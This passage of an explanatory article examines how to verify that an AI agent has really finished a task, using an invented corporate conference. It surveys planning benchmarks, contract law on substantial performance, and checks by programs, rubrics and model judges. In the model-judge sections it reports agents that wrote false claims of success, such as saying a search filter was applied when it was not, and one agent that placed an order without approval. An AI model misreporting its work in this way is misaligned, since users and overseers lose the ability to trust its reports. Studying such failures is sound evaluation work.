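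People at the company may also disagree about whether a soft requirement has been met. The brand manager might find a welcome speech too casual while the head of sales thinks it's perfect, and neither would be factually wrong. The brief therefore needs to specify whose judgement counts. Otherwise, the agent can report only that the materials seem to it to fit the brand.

### A planning system with a different check for each kind

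*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning system in which the user types each requirement in ordinary language and marks it as hard or soft. An AI model then writes three candidate plans, and the system checks the hard and soft requirements separately.

For hard requirements it uses *model checking*, in which a program checks every state a system can reach for violations of a logical rule. The rules must be in a formal notation, here linear temporal logic, which has symbols for ideas such as "always", "eventually" and "until". This notation suits rules about order, such as "no work may begin before permits are approved". One language model translates the user's sentence into the notation, and the system turns the result back into ordinary language so that the user can accept it or delete it and try again. Another language model converts each plan into a form the checker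 can read, and the checker then lists the hard rules the plan breaks.

For soft requirements, a *model judge* (an AI model that rates how well work meets a requirement) gives each plan one to five stars and writes an explanation. The system ranks the plans by how few hard rules they break, regardless of their stars.

The model checker's result is reliable only if the translations are accurate. Lee and colleagues compared 36 translated rules with versions that a researcher had written, and found an average similarity of 83%. They measured similarity by counting the character edits needed to turn one version into the other, so a harmless change of wording lowers the figure, while a missing condition may hardly affect it. One rule required someone to give the cook a snack during the cooking. The translation left out the cooking, so a plan with a snack at any time would have passed. Translated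 plans scored higher, at 97%, but there were only three of them. The system used GPT-4 and a small fine-tuned Llama model, both old by 2026, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

In the first user study, 12 people recruited through university mailing lists each planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. Each person tried four versions of the system, which used both soft and hard requirements, only soft ones, only hard ones, or neither. They rated the version with both higher than the version with neither on performance, usefulness and satisfaction, and they needed fewer rounds of corrections with it. They also found it more useful and satisfying than the version with only hard requirements, in which a single check took about three minutes.

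The full version was not rated significantly better than the version with only soft requirements on any measure, although it did need fewer corrections. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the evidence that formal checking helped comes mostly from the corrections and the interviews. The ratings also record only how good the participants thought the plans were, and nobody independently measured how many of the participants' requirements the finished plans met.

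The participants were much less forgiving about hard requirements. Six of them were especially frustrated when the system misread one or missed a violation, and one person called a single rule that it kept failing to check "a deal breaker". Some distrusted the stars, and one participant asked how a plan could get five stars when it had broken hard rules. This probably happened because the model judge received only the soft rules, so its rating didn't cover the hard ones. A user who saw five stars beside a conference that was $420 over budget could easily think they rated the whole plan.

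Lee and colleagues then gave the system to six professionals, three of whom worked at universities and used it to plan a welcome week, a graduation and a student fair. The six relied far more on hard requirements and often left the soft ones blank. But many of their hard requirements didn't fit the system's temporal logic, which deals with the order of events. For example, "stay within a $3500 budget" and "at least one faculty speaker" require adding and counting. A spreadsheet could check the budget. Lee and colleagues suggest that such a system should show users which rules it has formally verified and which it has only checked by looser means.

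U-Define checks plans, so even a perfect result would cover only the first meaning of "all done". If the agent also makes bookings, those would need other checks, as would most of what happens on the day of the event.

### Requirements that the brief never states

The professionals in the U-Define study had trouble listing all their requirements when a system prompted them, because they had done the work so often that they followed many of the rules on "autopilot". They also assumed that the system shared their background knowledge. One wrote "one year" to mean the nine months of an academic year, and the system treated it as twelve months. Another was surprised to see a week set aside to install a toilet, which usually takes a day. Experience makes people better at spotting faults in a plan, but apparently not at writing down the requirements that would have prevented them.

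*UserBench* (2025) tests how agents deal with incomplete briefs. In each task, a simulated user with a set of preferences makes a travel request, but at first gives only basic trip information and general needs, such as a hotel or a flight. The agent can learn a preference by asking about the right subject. If a fixed number of turns pass without progress, the user volunteers one at random. Either way, the user only hints at it. For the conference, a hint might be "a lot of our customers drive home the same evening", and the agent would have to work out that the last session shouldn't end at seven.

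The design lets the tester distinguish between agents that asked, waited or guessed. It also makes the agent's position easier than it would be in real life, because there is a complete list of preferences that the tester can compare the result with. A real user may not have a complete list. Easterbrook writes that people who see an early prototype usually think of many new things they would like it to do. The user of the conference agent might read the schedule and realize they want a longer lunch. It would be odd to say that the agent had failed to meet that requirement all along, or to insist that the schedule was finished.

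A verifier can check each stated requirement, but not the ones that nobody has thought of. It also has to judge which missing requirements the agent should have supplied for itself. Transport from the airport is one, because almost anyone who invites people from out of town would want it arranged. A ban on plastic lunch boxes is harder to guess. An agent that asks about everything would leave the user to do much of the planning, so it makes sense to ask when the answer would change a booking that is expensive to undo.

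### How small a shortfall is small enough

Few events go exactly to plan, so a user who insisted on perfection would call almost none of them a success. Courts have faced a similar problem in deciding how much of a contract a builder must carry out before the client has to pay. The best-known American case is *Jacob and Youngs v. Kent*, which New York's highest court decided in 1921.

The builder had put up a country house for about $77,000. The contract required pipe made in Reading, but through an oversight a subcontractor used some pipe from other manufacturers. This pipe differed only in the name stamped on it, and the owner's architect had inspected the deliveries without noticing. The owner moved in and didn't complain until the following year. By then, most of the pipe was inside the walls. He refused to pay the remaining $3,483.46 unless the builder replaced the pipe, which would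 have meant demolishing large parts of the house.

The court found for the builder by four votes to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the owner could deduct the difference in value between a house with Reading pipe and a house with the other pipe, which was close to nothing. Under this doctrine of *substantial performance*, a small, innocent departure from a contract doesn't forfeit the whole payment. To decide whether a departure is small enough, Cardozo weighed the purpose of the term, the desire it was meant to satisfy, the reason for the departure and how cruel it would be to enforce the term exactly. He did not extend the doctrine to deliberate departures, and he accepted that the parties could agree in plain words to make every detail a condition of payment. The dissenting judges thought the owner was entitled to the Reading pipe he had asked for, whatever his reason.

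Cardozo's factors work better for the conference than a percentage would. A $420 overspend is about 1% of the $40,000 cap. It hardly matters if the manager picked the cap as a round number, but it does if the cap is the most the manager may spend without a director's signature. One wrong lunch out of 80 is also about 1%, but it could be fatal for a guest with a severe allergy.

Even under this doctrine, a shortfall is not full performance. The builder had still broken the contract, and the court decided only what should follow from that. An agent can make the same distinction by reporting that it has finished, but that the total is $420 over budget once the service charge and tax are included. The user can then decide whether that matters. If the agent reports only "all done", it makes that decision for them, and they may not find out until the invoices arrive, just as the owner of the house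 didn't find out until the pipe was in the walls.

Soft requirements also have a legal counterpart in contracts that make payment depend on the client's satisfaction. When the work is a matter of personal taste, American courts generally allow the client to refuse payment if the dissatisfaction is honest. In *Gibson v. Cranage* (1878), a Michigan court held that a man didn't have to pay for a portrait of his late daughter that he disliked, because the artist had agreed that he would pay only if satisfied. For work that is mainly functional or commercial, courts tend to consider whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. In *Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983), General Motors had rejected the aluminium walls of a factory extension because the finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from an acute angle. The contract gave the owner the final decision on "artistic effect",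 but the court applied the reasonable person's standard because the walls were for a factory.

Rosset and colleagues' standard for browser agents, under which a task is finished if a reasonable user would consider it done, resembles the rule for the factory wall. It suits the coach, the hotel and most of the catering. For the tone of the welcome speech or the look of the signs, the company may prefer the rule for the portrait, with its brand manager deciding, as the client would, whether the work is acceptable. The brief would then have to name the brand manager, and the agent would have to send the signs over early enough to tell the printer in time if the brand manager rejected them.

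## Requirements that depend on one another

The brand manager's approval covers only the current signs, which will have to change if the conference moves to another room. Many of the conference's other requirements also affect each other. Because of this *interdependence*, a decision that helps meet one requirement can violate another, and an agent that completes every subtask correctly may still miss the goal.

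A plan can pass every separate check and still fail as a whole. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a five-day trip to Tennessee that an earlier version of its planning system arranged for four people on a $5,500 budget. An automatic evaluator gave the plan 100 out of 100 for completeness, transport, locations, meals and attractions, but the trip cost $9,358.90. The first two days cost $5,038.60, which left $461.40 for the other three. Each of the first two days had a place to stay, three meals and two attractions, and the evaluator caught the overspend only because it also added up the cost of the whole trip. It gave full marks for meals even though the travellers would have eaten all six meals on those two days at the same restaurant. Presumably it checked that each day had meals but didn't compare the days.

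### How one requirement affects another

The items in the conference budget draw on a *shared resource*. The prices of the venue, the lunches and the coach may each be reasonable, but the cap applies to their sum, so nobody can check it by looking at only one supplier. People's time is also a shared resource. If the venue has one technician, both tracks may need her at ten o'clock.

Some decisions also have to be made in sequence. The agent has to book the venue before it orders the signs, because the signs show room names. If it orders them first, they may follow the brand guide but direct people to a room the company never booked.

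*Compatibility* concerns decisions that are fine individually but conflict with each other, such as scheduling the same speaker for two sessions at the same hour. Each session passes when checked alone, so the conflict shows up only when someone compares them. Twenty requirements form 190 pairs, although the requirements in most pairs are unrelated. Comparing pairs wouldn't be enough for the budget, because the total may exceed the cap only when all seven lines are added together.

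A plan that meets all its requirements can stop meeting them when somebody changes one part of it. Such a *knock-on change* is easy to miss because it may affect a part that the user has already checked and the agent hasn't touched since.

### Fifteen more guests

Suppose the head of sales invites 15 more customers to the conference after the agent's report. They all live locally, so they don't need hotel rooms or seats on the coach, but they do need lunch. The conference now has 95 guests and needs a larger room, which costs $1,500 more.

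| Step | Added cost (US dollars) | Total (US dollars) | Against the cap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent's original report | – | 38,300 | 1,700 under |
| 15 more lunches at $95 | 1,425 | 39,725 | 275 under |
| Larger room | 1,500 | 41,225 | 1,225 over |

An agent that checks the total after changing the catering order will find $275 left and can truthfully report that the conference is still under budget. If it then books the larger room without checking again, that report becomes false.

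Either increase alone would have fitted within the original $1,700. If one agent handles the catering and another the venue, and each compares only its own increase with the $1,700, both will go ahead and together they will spend $2,925. Once the company has paid for the larger room, the remaining $200 will feed only two of the 15 new guests.

The move also makes the printed signs wrong because they direct people to the old room, even though their logo, colours and wording are as good as when the brand manager approved them. The $41,225 doesn't include the cost of replacing them.

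None of the earlier checks was a mistake. Each was valid for the version of the plan that it examined, and the plan has since changed. The user now has to work out which of them to repeat:

| Earlier check | After the change |
|---|---|
| The total is under $40,000 | Repeat: it is now $41,225 |
| The caterer's order matches the guest list | Repeat: the list has 15 more names |
| The caterer has every dietary request | Repeat: the new guests may have requests too |
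| The signs name the right rooms | Repeat: they name the old one |
| The signs follow the brand guide | Repeat for the replacement signs |
| The sound equipment suits the room | Repeat: the room is larger |
| No speaker has two sessions at once | Repeat if the larger room changes the timetable |
| The coach goes to the right place after the last flight | Still valid if the new room is in the same building |
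| The hotel has rooms for 20 guests | Still valid: the new guests are local |

Repeating every check after each change would be safest. This is easy for the budget, because a program can add up seven numbers at any time, but calling the caterer takes longer. For slower checks like that, the agent could record which version of the plan it checked and which facts it relied on, such as the number of guests or the name of the room. When one of those facts changes, the agent could tell the user that the check is out of date.

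Cutting $1,225 from the audiovisual equipment would bring the total back down to exactly $40,000, but someone would then have to make sure that people at the back of the larger room could still hear.

### The chance of meeting all 20 requirements

Suppose the conference has 20 requirements and the agent has a 97% chance of meeting each. This figure is invented, but it sounds like a good agent. If the requirements succeed or fail independently, the chance of meeting all of them is 0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times:

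0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

If the requirements failed independently, the agent would organise a faultless conference only slightly more than half the time. But there is no reason to expect independence when requirements depend on one another, and without it the success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 97%.

To see why, imagine 100 such conferences. Each requirement fails at three of them, which makes 60 failures in total. In the worst case, every failure happens at a different conference, so 60 conferences have one fault each and 40 have none. The result can't be lower than this, because 60 failures can't spoil more than 60 conferences. In the best case, all 20 requirements fail at the same three conferences and the other 97 are faultless. It can't be higher, because even a single requirement spoils three. For requirements with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the general rule is:

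1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)] ≤ P(all met) ≤ the smallest *p*

If the left side comes out negative, the lower limit is zero.

When requirements fail for the same reason, the proportion of conferences that meet every requirement moves closer to its upper limit. An agent with the wrong date in its notes will give that date to the venue, the caterer and the coach company, so these failures occur at the same conference and more of the others have none. Competition for money can have the opposite effect. If the budget covers a good sound system or enough signs but not both, the agent tends to fail at one or the other, and the failures are spread over more conferences.

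Whether faults share causes also matters to someone who can check only a few things. If most do, finding the right date on the caterer's order is some evidence that the coach company has it too, but if faults are independent, it is no evidence at all. For at least a 95% chance of a faultless conference, however the failures were related, an agent would need to meet each of the 20 requirements with a probability of 99.75%.

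In all these cases the agent meets 97% of its requirements on average, so the average doesn't show whether it delivers 40 faultless conferences or 97.

### TravelPlanner in 2024

Researchers who test planning agents now often report both numbers. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The agent searches a fixed database of nearly four million entries, most of them flights, and returns an itinerary, which a program then checks.

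Researchers in this field call a requirement a *constraint*, and TravelPlanner has three kinds. Environment constraints come from the database, which may have no flight between two cities on the travel date. Eight commonsense constraints apply even though the request doesn't mention them, such as that the traveller shouldn't visit the same restaurant twice and must meet the accommodation's minimum stay. The "hard" constraints are the ones the user states, such as a budget, a type of room or a refusal to fly. A program can test the commonsense constraints just as definitely, so they would also count as hard requirements in the sense used for the conference.

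Xie and colleagues hired 20 graduate students to write a valid plan for every request, and each plan took about 12 minutes. They then reset each budget using the cost of the student's plan. This proved that every request had a solution and left the agents little money to spare.

They scored the agents with two ratios:

- *Micro pass rate* = constraints met across all plans ÷ constraints that apply across all plans
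- *Macro pass rate* = plans that meet every constraint of a given kind ÷ all plans

The *final pass rate* is the share of plans that meet all commonsense and hard constraints. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) still uses all three measures.

GPT-4-Turbo met 63.3% of the commonsense constraints on the 1,000 test requests, but only 2.0% of its plans met all eight. Its final pass rate was 0.6%, and no other model that had to search for its own information produced a passing plan. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the necessary information, its final pass rate rose to 4.4%. A simple program that always looked for the cheapest option met 72.0% of the commonsense constraints but produced no plan that met all of them.

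Budgets and minimum stays were particularly difficult. Xie and colleagues point out that both require an agent to consider how its current choice will affect later ones. A cheap room for the first night is a bad choice if the owner requires a stay of at least three nights and the traveller leaves for another city the next day.

### Better plans, with the gap still there

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Although Bui and colleagues' newer system runs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it passes 52.65% of the TravelPlanner test, which they describe as the best result so far. They mainly compare it with other systems in which a language model builds the itinerary, so the comparison doesn't show how a conventional planning program would do.

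The gap is smaller but still there. The system meets 94.62% of commonsense constraints, and 67.00% of its plans meet all eight. If the eight constraints failed independently and equally often, 64% of plans would meet them all. The lowest share possible at that rate is 57%. The actual result is close to what independent failures would produce, but one system on one test is weak evidence of how faults at a conference would be related.

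On the test set, the system met 50.47% of the constraints that users stated, but 66.05% of its plans met all of theirs. The share of constraints met is usually the higher of the two figures. It can be lower because it gives more weight to plans with more constraints, and the system probably did worse on those. On the smaller validation set it was higher, at 76.85% compared with 63.33%.

Bui and colleagues also tracked whether agents stayed within budget over five-day trips. An agent that planned the days in sequence was within budget 98% of the time on day 1 and 42% on day 5. They attribute this to "constraint drift", in which the model attends less to the original budget as search results build up in its input. Some decline would be likely anyway, because spending accumulates. But their own system, which plans the days separately and keeps a shared record of the budget, was still within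 budget 91% of the time on day 5.

Agents still have difficulty when the request changes. In FlexTravelBench, a related test, the user adds constraints after the agent has made a first plan. Bui and colleagues' system passed 43.72% of the time when the user added a budget or the number of travellers, a change similar to the one with the 15 guests. It passed 37.42% of the time when the user added two constraints one after the other.

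### PlanningBench and its checklists

*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 30 kinds of planning, from exam timetables to emergency evacuations. The closest to the conference is planning team-building events, which involves programmes, venues and logistics, limits on time and budget, and changes in who takes part.

Twenty annotators and a group of researchers first studied real planning work and turned it into a catalogue of tasks and constraints. A language model then creates each problem by picking a task and adding up to three basic constraints, such as capacity limits, up to two of medium difficulty, and at most one hard one. One hard constraint requires revising a plan while changing as few people, times and resources as possible. For the conference, making fewer changes would also leave fewer checks to repeat.

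The model writes these choices up as a complete problem with a checklist. A second model attempts the problem, and a third marks the attempt. If the attempt meets every item on the checklist, the system makes a harder version. People then review the problems. In one batch, 13.85% needed substantial correction before Zhao and colleagues could use them.

The final test has 467 problems. An answer counts toward "All-pass" only if it satisfies every item on its checklist, while "Avg-pass" is the average share of items satisfied. A model judge marks the answers, so its errors affect both scores.

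| Model | All-pass (%) | Avg-pass (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | 63.17 | 92.35 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 58.56 | 84.60 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 58.09 | 90.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.25 | 88.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 37.13 | 80.21 |
| Qwen3-30b-moe | 12.15 | 57.40 |
| Qwen3-8b | 0.00 | 22.79 |

The best model satisfied more than 90% of the items but still got over a third of the plans wrong. GPT-5.4 solved slightly more problems completely with high reasoning than with medium, but its average score was more than five points lower. High reasoning might therefore suit a user who needs a faultless plan, and medium reasoning one who can fix small faults. Newer models probably score higher.

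Models did worse on problems with longer checklists. GPT-5.4 with extra-high reasoning passed 63.4% of problems with two to six items, but 40.0% of those with 15 or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 62.1% on single-item problems to 20.0% on those with the longest checklists. Wrong calculations or assignments were by far the most common fault in failed answers, making up 65.5% of the best model's errors, while omitted constraints made up 15.1%. If that pattern holds for planning conferences, asking an agent whether it has considered every requirement would miss most of the faults, because the agent usually considered the requirement and got it wrong.

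The problems contain all the information needed to solve them, and the models don't have to search for or book anything. An agent organising a real event may also be relying on a quote that is out of date.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on 300 PlanningBench problems and tested it on TravelPlanner. The share of requirements it satisfied rose from 80.84% to 91.93%, and the share of its plans that were fully correct rose from 28.85% to 46.86%. The gap between the two measures narrowed from 52 percentage points to 45. An earlier batch of about 1,000 training problems had brought no clear improvement. Zhao and colleagues suspect that those problems accepted too many answers and rewarded the model for partly correct plans, so they did little to teach it to make all the parts fit.

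### Searching over every requirement at once

Unlike an agent that makes one decision after another, a conventional planning program, or *solver*, starts from a formal list of the available choices and constraints and searches for a combination of choices that satisfies all the constraints together. If an early choice leaves no acceptable later ones, the solver drops it and tries another.

A program can solve small problems by trying every possibility. If the conference's six speakers give one talk each in three time slots and two rooms, there are 720 possible timetables, which a program can check almost instantly. For this reason, *SAMULE* (Ge, Romeo and colleagues, 2025) leaves calendar scheduling out of its tests of language-model agents.

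Larger problems need better methods, such as the formal planner that *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) uses both to create problems and to check language models' answers. In one problem, an agent has to reach a red ball in a set of connected rooms, which takes four actions without constraints. The constraints forbid the agent to unlock the green door and require it to visit a certain room and, at that point or later, to have a purple box in another room. With them, the shortest plan takes 14 actions. *LEXICON* builds the constraints into the problem description, so that the planner can reach the goal only by respecting them, and then finds the shortest plan. DeepSeek R1's answer to this problem ignored the purple box.

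OpenAI's o3, an old model by 2026, found a shortest plan for 76% of block-stacking problems with one constraint, 30% with three and none with ten. A user planning a conference doesn't need the shortest plan, but most of the models that Mantenoglou and colleagues tested also failed to find any valid plan for most of the ten-constraint problems. The formal planner's answers are guaranteed to be correct, and the whole system created and checked problems about ten times faster than the models could solve them.

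An agent can get some of the benefit without a full search. In Bui and colleagues' system, several planners work on different days of a trip at once, while a small program tracks the total spent and the places already chosen. The program accepts or rejects each proposed choice before the next planner can make one. At the conference, it would accept the 15 extra lunches, reduce the remaining money to $275 and reject the larger room. Without this program, the pass rate on the validation set fell from 52.78% to 43.2%. The program prevents overspending, repeated venues and conflicting modes of transport, but the language model has to handle everything else, including whether the timing works.

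All these methods apply only to requirements that someone has *formalised*, or written in a form the program can use. Mantenoglou and colleagues say that formalising requirements is intricate and takes considerable knowledge of the subject. In the conference example, the cap, the number of seats and the speakers' times are fairly easy to formalise, but "friendly and plain" isn't.

A missing requirement can be worse with a solver than with a careless planner, because the solver searches thoroughly for any saving the rules allow. Suppose the company asks a solver to bring the $41,225 conference under $40,000, and the formal description covers the guests' seats, meals and hotel rooms but not how they get there. The solver can remove the $1,800 for transport, which brings the total to $39,425. It can then prove that the plan satisfies every constraint it was given, even though 20 guests have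 no transport from the airport.

An agent that talks to the user can discover the missing constraint first. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) tests this with travel requests in which the agent has to draw out preferences the user hasn't stated, and with others that the agent should recognise it can't solve. Planning the conference takes both abilities. The agent would have to ask whether the company can do without the coach and, if it can't, tell the user that 95 guests in the larger room won't fit the budget unless something else changes.

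## Automatic checks: programs, rubrics and model judges

A solver can check a plan before anyone acts on it. After an agent has done the work, such as making bookings, a program can inspect the records that the work changed, or a checker can mark the work against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. A model judge can read the trace or the finished result and decide whether the agent succeeded.

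Checking a plan usually takes much less work than making one. The students who wrote trips for TravelPlanner spent about 12 minutes on each, but a program can test a finished itinerary almost instantly. It can also repeat exactly the same test after every change. When the head of sales adds 15 guests to the conference, a program could recalculate the budget, count the seats in the larger room and compare the room names on the signs with the booking. A person could do this too, but might start skipping checks after several changes.

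### A program that reads the records

*VibeLifeBench* (2026) tests AI assistants on 200 everyday tasks, such as planning a family trip or coordinating a renovation, which typically last about a month of simulated time. The assistant works with 22 imitation services, including email, a calendar, a bank and a travel booking site. A program then checks the data in those services, along with the assistant's files, sent emails and replies, rather than relying on the assistant's claims about what it has done.

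Each check has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a booking kept to the budget cap, and a weight that reflects its importance:

score = 100 × (weight of the checks passed ÷ weight of all the checks)

The median task has 58 checks. Some test whether the assistant acted in time, some test whether it stayed within limits that apply throughout the task, and others test the final result. Exceeding a hard budget lowers the score far more than a cosmetic mistake does. The best of the seven models tested scored 32.5 out of 100.

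For the conference, a similar program could add up the costs, look for a speaker due in both rooms at once, and compare the coach's departure time with the last flight's arrival. Each test takes a few lines of code if the facts are in a spreadsheet or database. If the caterer confirmed the nine dietary requests in an informal email, something has to extract them first, and that step can introduce mistakes.

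The result is valid only for the moment the program ran. *VibeLifeBench* includes 1,483 changes that happen without notification, such as a flight being marked as delayed. If the last flight to the conference moves from six o'clock to eight, the coach check will fail the next time it runs, but someone has to schedule that run.

### What a simulated event platform records

*AgentOmnia* (Jiang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes about 5,000 simulated services for training agents, including a platform for planning corporate events. The platform's event record contains the name, city, start and end times, status and budget, with codes that link to the venue, suppliers and agendas. The venue record contains the address, capacity, amenities, cost range, available times, contact details and a rating.

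One task on the platform asks an agent to sort out several half-planned events. A rubric item awards three points for an event called EVT003 if the agent confirms the provisional venue booking and an active supplier with a high enough rating, gets the draft agenda approved, and keeps the budget consistent with the supplier's work. If the provisional booking for another event, EVT008, can't be confirmed, the agent must leave that event unfinished. A check can therefore reward an agent for not declaring an event ready, as long as whoever wrote the check anticipated the situation.

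If the invented conference were on this platform, a program could confirm that the venue holds 86 people and that a caterer is among the suppliers. But the event record has no field for who eats what, whether the coach waits for the last flight, or how the signs look. Other records could hold some of these facts if someone created the fields and a person or program filled them in.

The simulation also has no hotel or caterer outside the database. Once a booking's status is "confirmed", the venue is booked, because no manager could have rented the hall to someone else. The domain assumptions in Zave and Jackson's formula are therefore true by construction. A real booking system records what the venue has promised, and the venue can break that promise even when the record is accurate.

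A check can also pass because its search was faulty. Jiang and colleagues describe an agent that had to assess whether an event, the Blue Harbor Partner Workshop, was ready to go ahead. It searched by name, city and status but left the other filters as empty text. The search apparently tried to match the empty text exactly, so it found nothing, and the agent concluded that the event was not on record. A program that searches the conference timetable for clashes could fail in the same way and report none when some exist. Someone could test the program by adding a clash to a copy of the timetable and checking that the program finds it.

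### Programs that reject good work

Test programs for computer agents seem to reject good work more often than they pass bad work. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a manual audit of every run that the test scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, had passed, and none had been passed wrongly. Among the runs the scripts had failed, however, one annotator identified 37 successful runs and another identified 35, with 34 in common. In one of these runs, the agent had saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only a few names such as "Huashan Mountain.jpg". In another, the agent had added a column at position D, but the script checked only column C.

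In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five sets of tests had recorded as failures. Two AI models judged every run, and two groups of people independently judged 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. They found that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 the agent had succeeded, and in the other seven the task was impossible, for example because it asked for the battery level of a machine with no battery data. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it doesn't show how often the same tests pass bad work.

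The programs' accuracy depended heavily on what they compared. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs from WorkArena, whose programs check fields in a business system's records. They found five wrong verdicts out of 23 for WebArena, whose programs often compare the agent's written answer with an expected one. In one case, a WebArena program failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations.

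*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern. It compared automatic verdicts on 1,302 runs by web agents with the labels of six experts, who marked runs as successes or failures. The experts considered 83.8% of the runs that the official test programs passed to be successful (*precision*), but the programs passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful (*recall*). In one task, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The program accepted only the park's name, so an answer that named Acadia National Park in a full sentence would fail.

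A program can therefore check the number of seats on the coach more reliably than the wording of the coach company's reply. A program that searches the caterer's email for "nine dietary requests" would reject "all 9 special meals noted". More flexible matching would accept that reply, but it could also accept "we can't do all 9 special meals".

Somebody also has to write the tests. The effort is justified for researchers, who can reuse a test on every new agent. But the company may hold this conference only once, in which case reading the timetable might be quicker than writing a check for speakers booked in two rooms at once. A firm that runs 30 similar events a year could reuse that check.

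### Marking against a rubric

A rubric can cover requirements that are hard to represent in a database. The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built for browser agents, first has a language model write a rubric for each task. A flaw in the rubric can cause errors in every later step. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics accounted for roughly half of the improvement in the verifier's agreement with people.

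The model writes the rubric from the user's goal alone, before seeing any record of the agent's actions. When Rosset and colleagues had a model write the rubric and mark the agent's work against it in one step, the model tended to choose criteria that fitted what the agent had done. For the conference, a model that had already read about a coach booking might include "a coach is booked" as a criterion but omit the requirement that the coach meet the last flight.

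A common fault in these rubrics is the *phantom criterion*, a condition that the task neither states nor needs. For example, a rubric for the conference might require a keynote speaker, although the brief asks only for six speakers in two tracks. Deleting every unstated condition would also remove ones the event needs, such as the coach from the airport. Someone has to decide which unstated conditions to keep, and a user could do this by reading a one-page rubric before the agent starts.

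Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. In one of Rosset and colleagues' examples, the user wants organic blueberries or, if there are none, ordinary ones. The rubric marks both criteria as conditional, and the verifier drops whichever doesn't apply once it has determined what the shop had. The conference rubric could do the same for a coach or, if none is available, taxis.

Rubrics can also deduct points several times for one mistake, for example when an agent gives the same wrong date to three suppliers. The Universal Verifier is designed to deduct points only for the original error. This measures the agent's work more fairly, but the score then doesn't reflect that the user has three bookings to correct.

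For the same reason, it gives separate scores for process and outcome. The process score is the points earned divided by the points available under the criteria that apply. It doesn't penalise the agent for obstacles beyond its control, such as a sold-out product or a website that requires a login. The outcome score is a yes or no. When Rosset and colleagues applied the verifier to 597 runs by an agent using GPT-5, it judged that 63.5% had succeeded on process, but only 39.9% on outcome. An agent that contacts every hotel in town and finds them all full has followed a good process, but it fails on outcome because 20 guests still have no rooms. A user needs the outcome score to know whether the conference is ready, while the process score is more useful for deciding whether to use the same agent again.

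A rubric written in advance also can't list every unrequested action an agent might take. The Universal Verifier therefore searches the trace separately for unrequested actions with real consequences, such as buying a warranty along with a product. Such a search might have found the catering order that an agent placed without approval in Manchester.

If all 20 requirements of the conference carry equal weight, a plan that omits transport but meets the rest scores 95%. *VibeLifeBench* reduces this problem by giving critical checks more weight, but a user who asked for everything still needs to know which item failed. A percentage is useful for comparing two agents, but much less useful for deciding whether guests should travel.

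### A model as judge

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a model judge called WebJudge for agents that use live websites. It works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, such as the location and minimum rating of a restaurant.
2. It describes each screenshot from the run and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. It keeps only those that reach a threshold, because a long run can contain more images than a model can handle well.
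3. It reads the task, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions, and returns "success" or "failure".

WebJudge ignores the agent's final message, because Xue and colleagues found that such messages often contain made-up claims. Similarly, one could check the arrangements for a conference without reading the agent's statement that they are complete.

The Universal Verifier extends the second step. It rates every screenshot against every criterion in the rubric and keeps the most relevant ones for each criterion. This makes a single screenshot that is relevant only to the hotel booking less likely to be missed among 50 screenshots of menus. If the screenshots contradict the agent's account, the screenshots take precedence.

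A model judge could catch faults in the conference that would be tedious to write programs to detect. It can process a caterer's reply in any wording, and if the venue wrote "we can hold the hall for you until Friday", it could detect that this isn't a booking. It could also flag "You are late. You cannot come in." as unfriendly, although the brand manager would still make the final decision. But it can't taste the food or see which way the signs face, and if the agent never asked the hotel about late arrivals, the trace may contain nothing about them for the judge to check.

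Model judges also tend to accept the agent's claims. Lù and colleagues describe a task in which the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and stated in its reasoning that this was the right one. The judge, which had no screenshot to check this against, repeated the claim and passed the run. In another case, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge passed that run too. A third agent put a box of cereal in a shopping cart without buying it, and the judge described the purchase as complete.

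None of the 12 model judges in that study had a precision above 70%, so experts considered at least 30% of the runs each judge passed to be failures. The judges usually overestimated agents' success rates, while the test programs underestimated them. On one set of visual tasks, the experts counted 35.9% of the runs by an agent using GPT-4o as successful, compared with 47.8% for a model judge and 17.4% for the test programs.

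Judges were even less reliable at detecting unwanted side effects. Lù and colleagues tested four versions of a GPT-4o mini judge, and only about 7% of the runs each version flagged for side effects had any. A user who received these warnings about a conference would quickly stop reading them. The study's models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later judges do better in some respects.

### Error rates in 2026

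Rosset and colleagues compared three judges on the same runs by Fara-7B, a small browser agent. Their own staff labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators labelled another 106. They also ran the two older judges with GPT-5.2, the model that the Universal Verifier uses, to test whether a newer model alone would improve those judges. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the staff-labelled runs and the second is for the runs labelled by outside annotators.

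| Judge and model | Failed runs it wrongly passed (%) | Successful runs it wrongly rejected (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 45 / 60 | 24 / 12 |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 10 / 28 | 44 / 18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22 / 40 | 33 / 12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7 / 26 | 57 / 29 |
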